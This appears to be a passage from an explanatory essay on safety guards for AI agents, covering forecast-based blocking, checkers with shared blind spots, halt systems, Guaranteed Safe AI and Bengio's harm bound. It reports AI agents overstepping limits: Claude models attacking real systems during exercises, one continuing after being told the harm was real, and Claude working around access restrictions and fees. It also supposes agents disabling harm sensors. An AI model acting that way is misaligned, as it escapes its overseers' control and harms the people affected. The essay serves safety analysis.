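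The forecasts tended to get less accurate the further ahead they went. Overall accuracy often hid this decline because most steps are safe, and a predictor can get those right while missing many of the risky ones.

In the most revealing test, the team deliberately altered the forecasts. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the Qwen agent's safety score by 3.5 points and lowered its completion score by 10.5. When the forecasts were inverted, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so some of the benefit of blocking seems to come from obstructing the agent, whether or not the forecast is right.

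SafePred's much better completion scores don't necessarily contradict this. Many of its test tasks contained planted instructions, and an agent is more likely to finish its real task if a guard stops it from following those instructions.

### A checker with the same blind spots

A second language model may miss the same harms as the first. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and a checker misses 10% of the harmful actions in a benchmark. If their mistakes are independent, 1 harmful action gets through per 1,000 tasks.

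An agent often proposes a harmful action because it hasn't foreseen the harm. If a checker misses 10% of harmful actions on a benchmark, it might be expected to miss about 1 of 10 that its agent proposes. But if 8 of those 10 come from gaps in knowledge that the checker shares, it misses all 8 and 10% of the other 2. About 8 harmful actions get through, even though the benchmark figure is correct. Developers should therefore measure a checker's miss rate on the harmful actions that its own agent proposes.

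An obvious remedy is to use a different model as the predictor, as SafePred's main tests did when Qwen3-Max checked GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues used the same model as agent and predictor by default. When they tried two other predictors with the Qwen agent, blocking still improved safety but reduced task completion. They didn't measure how often the agent and the predictor missed the same hazards, so it is unclear how much a different model helps.

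Two different models can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation", when a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A checker given the same information would probably have predicted no real harm either. A simple program that tested the network connection could have detected the configuration mistake.

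A correct prediction might not have stopped the agent. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. This is a good reason to give the checker a veto instead of letting the agent decide what to do with a warning.

Prompt injection creates a similar problem, since a checker that reads the same web page as the agent also reads the attacker's text. ProbGuard is less exposed because it predicts by counting, without a language model. ShieldAgent uses code for the final logic but relies on language models to extract the rules and establish many of the facts, so the code can apply valid logic to a false statement.

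Running the action in a copy of the system can reveal results that neither model predicted. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the Qwen agent, which scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Each test covered only one action, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would instead require a proof or bound covering the system's behaviour.

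### After the refusal

When Winfield's engine rules out an action, the controller picks another from a short list. A language model can look for another way to get the result the guard was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some US government sites. In two of the report's four categories, Claude worked around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data. Anthropic found that the known cases had minimal real-world impact, but the workarounds suggest that when a guard blocks an action and asks for another, the model may propose a different route to the same result.

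Each new attempt also gives the checker another chance to approve a harmful action by mistake, as with the planner that had twenty candidate actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem with a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access after finding kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

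A guard could therefore treat repeated refusals as a danger sign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company already uses to detect aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. The first time it detects one of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task immediately suits a suspected escape, but an agent that merely forgot to check a backup should probably get another try.

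People also need a way to stop an agent when every earlier check has failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

If the office agent deletes ten records a second, it can delete all 300 in 30 seconds, before the halt takes effect. A guard that relies on such a halt has to predict at least 35 seconds ahead, just as the care robot had to allow for its braking time. A script that the model has already started may also keep running after the model's output is stopped.

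The manager can make the job safer to interrupt by having the agent copy all the records first and delete nothing until someone has compared the two systems. If the agent stops halfway through copying, the care home has some duplicate records to tidy up, but the nurses can still find every resident's medication list.

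## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Most guards for language-model agents rely on a model's judgement at some point, so nobody can state how likely they are to let a harmful action through. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful systems should state that probability and support it with a proof or a bound. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors.

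Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may start to drive aggressively around it once they get used to it. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

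### What goes in and what comes out

The framework has three components:

- The world model takes a state and an action. It returns one or more probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe.
- The safety specification takes a policy and a world model. It returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the policy never scalds anyone in that model.
- The verifier takes the same policy and world model and computes that number, or a range that contains it.

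The system qualifies if the verifier's result is in an acceptable range, which the public should ideally help to choose. Suppose the policy has to be safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. It passes if the verifier returns "99.95% to 100%" but fails if the verifier returns "99% to 100%", even though it may be safe enough. A verifier that can't narrow its range therefore causes false refusals.

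Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs. But the guarantee is always relative to the world model, as it is for shields and predictive safety filters.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels in one column don't correspond to those in the next:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
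|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people wrote | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
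| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules with some learned neural terms | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
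| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says a strong guarantee is possible only with a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 includes a formal proof that the probability of failure is zero. People don't need to read such a proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

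On these scales, SafePred's specification would be at about level 2 because a language model interprets its policies. The shield for the hot-water tank has a hand-written rule (level 3) and a proof (level 9). A high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model shows only that a black box predicts no harm.

### A bath that must not scald

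Dalrymple and colleagues list possible applications ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. The example here is much smaller and uses invented numbers. The care home installs a heated bath. Once a minute, a neural network reads the thermometer and decides whether to heat the water for the next minute. It has learned how warm each resident likes the bath.

The safety specification is that the water must have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 44°C during a 30-minute bath.

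In the world model, the heater warms the water by at most 0.5°C a minute, and the water never gets warmer while the heater is off. Each thermometer reading has a one-in-a-million chance of being off by more than 0.5°C.

The verifier has to prove only that the network always switches the heater off when the reading is 43°C or higher. If the reading is below 43°C, the water is below 43.5°C, so another minute of heating can't take it past 44°C. If the reading is 43°C or higher, the heater is off and the water gets no warmer. A bath that starts at or below 44°C therefore stays there unless the thermometer has one of its rare large errors. Over 30 readings, the chance of such an error is at most 30 in a million, which is within the 100 in a million that the specification allows.

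Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks during operation for signs that the world model is wrong. Suppose a resident turns on the hot tap, which the model leaves out, and it warms the water by 0.4°C a minute. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one may never detect this, because thermometer error could explain a rise of 0.4°C. A better monitor compares each reading with every earlier one since the heater went off. The model allows a difference of at most 1°C, so this monitor detects the problem within six minutes. By then the water could have reached 46.4°C, so the monitor may still be too late to prevent a violation.

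When the monitor detects a mismatch, a simple backup circuit turns off the heater and the hot water supply and calls a carer. It doesn't drain the bath, because that would leave the resident wet and cold. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup system has a smaller specification of its own and a world model with weaker assumptions.

The guarantee covers one bath. Limiting its duration makes the proof easier, and the system can require a new check before the next bath.

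### When the world model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubt about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the bath, suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 per minute. Over 30 minutes, the chance that the model is wrong at some point could be 0.3%, which is thirty times the total risk that the specification allows. The specification allows a risk of 100 in a million, and the thermometer already accounts for 30 of those, so ε would have to be at most about 2 in a million per minute. It is hard to see how anyone could justify putting the chance that a resident touches the hot tap that low.

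The verifier can instead check that the policy is safe for every behaviour in a set of possible ones. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be very hard to interpret. In the bath example, the model would allow the resident to turn on the tap at any moment, so no network that controls only the heater could pass. This failure is useful because it shows that the bath needs a temperature limiter on the tap.

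A third option is to keep many candidate models and use data to estimate how plausible each one is. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give an improbable model that predicts a disaster.

### Cautious theories that are still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by bounding the probability of harm. The paper calls each candidate world model a theory and gives it a prior, which is its probability before any data. Each observation raises or lowers that probability, and the updated probability is the theory's posterior.

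Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is right. If the members' predictions were averaged, the others could outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. Taking the most pessimistic prediction would be safe, but every action could then be blocked because of one implausible theory. They therefore look for the most pessimistic prediction among theories that are still plausible.

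This result has two main versions, both proved. The simpler one multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts. The proof doesn't show how to calculate how much data is enough.

The stronger version holds from the first observation. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If

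α < δ × the true theory's prior,

the bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a care robot wants to drive past a closed door at full speed. If the door opens as it passes, the robot will hit whoever comes out. There are three theories about how often this would happen. Before driving past itself, the robot uses a hallway camera to observe a series of equally long intervals in which the door stays closed:

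| Chance that the door opens | Prior | After 5 quiet intervals | After 10 quiet intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| 40% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

After five intervals, the average predicted risk is 3.5%. The simpler method's three products are 0.008, 0.023 and 0.004, so it picks the middle theory and gives a bound of 10%. If the most pessimistic theory is true, that bound is wrong, because five observations weren't enough.

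For the stronger method, let δ be 5%. The lowest prior is 10%, so α must be below 0.5%, and this example uses 0.4%. After five intervals, the pessimistic theory's posterior is 1.0%, still high enough to keep it, so the bound is 40%. After seven, its posterior falls just below 0.4% and the bound drops to 10%. If the door stays closed, the bound reaches 1% after 51 intervals, compared with 17 for the simpler method.

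The stronger method can still discard the truth. If the door really opens 40% of the time, there is a 2.8% chance of seven quiet intervals in a row. The theorem guarantees that the total probability of such misleading sequences is at most 5%.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if one of the theories is true and has a prior above zero. Suppose the door opens constantly at lunchtime, but the robot watched it only in the afternoon. None of the three theories accounts for lunchtime, so the bound gives no protection during that period.

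The theories must also form a list, which can be infinite. The simpler version further requires that no two theories make identical predictions and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The stronger version drops both conditions, so it can handle residents who start opening the door when they hear the robot, as long as one theory describes that behaviour.

But the stronger version requires knowing a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which is hard outside an invented example. With a long list of theories, the limit could be tiny. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005 for the same 95% guarantee. The guard would then keep many far-fetched theories, some of which would probably predict disaster.

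Bengio and colleagues' experiment had this problem even with only 1,024 candidate reward rules. An agent repeatedly chose between ten options, and an explosion ended the run if the reward was too high. The guard refused almost everything when α was very small, but when α was large it refused little and runs often ended in an explosion. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the candidate rules' predictions, so the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage for the cautious method.

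Small risks also added up, as they do with shields. When the guard allowed a 10% risk per action, the agent often died even if the guard used the true theory.

Another difficulty is that the data contain only *recorded* harm. Suppose the robot has a sensor that records collisions. While the sensor works, the theories "harm means hitting someone" and "harm means the sensor records a hit" fit the data equally well. An agent could exploit this by disabling the sensor. Bengio and colleagues therefore count tampering as harm. If α is small enough, the correct theory very probably stays on the list until the first tampering, so the guard can refuse that attempt.

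### Scientist AI

The bound assumes the posteriors can be calculated, but doing this exactly is impractical for realistic sets of theories. One possible way to approximate them is Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would try to explain and predict the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an early version in which a neural network learns to produce theories in proportion to their posteriors. Training would favour theories that translate into plain language and back with little error, so that people could inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues place this version at level 2 on the world model scale, or level 4 if the theories pass further checks.

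*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses Scientist AI as a possible safer path, cites the harm bound. The bound is well suited to use with Scientist AI. An ordinary agent would propose actions, the Scientist AI would supply plausible theories about their effects, and the bound would determine which actions to block.

However, the theorem assumes exact posteriors, and a neural network would only estimate them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the risk that the agent learns to find loopholes in the estimate.

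### Descent or resemblance

The monitor, backup and verifier look a lot like the safety filters that roboticists and control engineers had already built. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't cite Winfield's consequence engine, the original shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, or Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filters.

The closest works it cites are a 2016 paper on safety constraints in reinforcement learning, by Sebastian Junges and colleagues, and a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning with logical rules. Two of Junges's co-authors, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu, later worked on shields. The framework and shields therefore share some origins in formal verification. The citations provide no evidence that the framework descends from consequence engines or predictive safety filters.

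Indirect influence is possible without a citation, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of it. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a different predecessor, Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

Bengio and colleagues cite Jansen's probabilistic shields, but write only that blocking actions in this way "resembles" shielding. The link to formal definitions of harm is more direct, since Dalrymple and colleagues cite the causal definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, and Halpern is one of their co-authors.

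### A £59 million programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

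ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, including work on languages for world models and certificates for rules in temporal logic. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams began work on applications in April 2025. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would train AI to use the tools.

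ARIA cancelled that last part in late 2025 and moved the money into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the non-profit would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway.

It then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large groups of AI agents produce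 verified software and control systems.

A funding call that opened the same month offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team to attack them (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

The results so far are preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems, but a verified AI running a supply chain is still some way off.

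ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. But the programme ends in 2027 and may never test its original idea on a powerful AI in a physical industry. Ammann still hopes to reach systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and to certify the combination.

### Proofs get cheaper

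Dalrymple's expectation that AI would soon be good at proofs held up well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work done with the formal verification firm Theorem. For comparison, proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct had taken 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

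Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. Nobody could read either amount, but nobody has to, because a small proof checker verifies the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. The checker also doesn't have the blind spots that a second language model would have if it reviewed the proofs.

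The proofs cover much less than the general claim that a library is safe. In one example from Anthropic, the guarantee is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

The world model and specification are also unusually easy to write for software of this kind. The world model mainly has to describe what each processor instruction does, which chip designers have already documented, and everyone agrees that the specification should forbid a program from corrupting its own memory. Both are harder to write for a care home robot, because no similar document describes how a resident will behave, and people disagree about when the robot should accept her refusal to wash.

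In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has shifted to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. AI can help with these too, but a proof checker can't detect a badly chosen rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from plain language into formal rules are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong.

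For example, the care home's manager might tell the office agent to delete a medication record only after the new system has saved it. A translator could turn this into "delete a record only after running the copy command". The agent could provably follow that rule and still delete the 40 records that the new system had silently rejected.

Making proofs easier to produce also can't remove the mathematical limits on verification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that check AI agents. A gatekeeper can work within such a limit by refusing whatever it can't certify, though some of those refusals will be mistaken. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. This fits runtime monitoring better than certifying a system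 once and not checking it again.

### No adequate model of people and society

The most serious objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough, especially where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies.

One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing people to do anything within stated limits. This works well over short distances and times. Römer and colleagues' robot arm allowed for a person moving in any direction and still finished most of its tasks. The approach works much less well for an agent that sends emails. If the model allows the recipient to respond in any way, some of those responses will be harmful, and the verifier could approve almost nothing, as in the freezing robot problem.

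They also argue that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. However, a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover every action it might approve. The AI may also make its predictions with a neural network that no expert can audit.

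Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a precise bound may make people too confident in them.

### Harms the specification leaves out

The heated bath meets its specification even if a resident sits in water at 15°C for half an hour. An engineer can add a minimum temperature, but that would not stop the resident from slipping, or from panicking when the door closes. Each new rule covers only a harm that somebody thought of. This problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable, because a system that searches harder for ways to satisfy a rule is more likely to find a way its designers would hate.

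Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. AI systems could criticise a draft specification or find cases where two drafts conflict, which people could then judge. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective. Regulators and the public can challenge a written specification much more easily than a company's private training process.

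These replies are convincing for narrow rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Such rules could prevent terrible outcomes without a general definition of harm. A general-purpose assistant would need a specification much closer to level 7, a complete account of what people want in every context, which nobody knows how to write.

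### Proofs and the physical world

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, so it can remain valid when the real system fails. If the bath's thermometer comes loose and hangs in the cool air, the water gets too hot even though the theorem is still true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats how well the verified model matches the real system as part of the quality of formal evidence.

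Attackers can create a mismatch deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some verified systems have been vulnerable to attacks that exploit the physical properties of their hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents gives no protection against this.

In reply, they propose extending the proofs to the hardware. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then build larger systems from them. In the most ambitious version, the world model itself would follow from the laws of physics, though they admit this would take an immense amount of computation. The runtime monitor and the backup would deal with any remaining mismatches.

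There is some evidence that proofs about software can hold up in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The testers were looking for weaknesses in the helicopter's computers, where the proofs applied, but the proofs would not help against physical hazards such as ice on the rotor blades.
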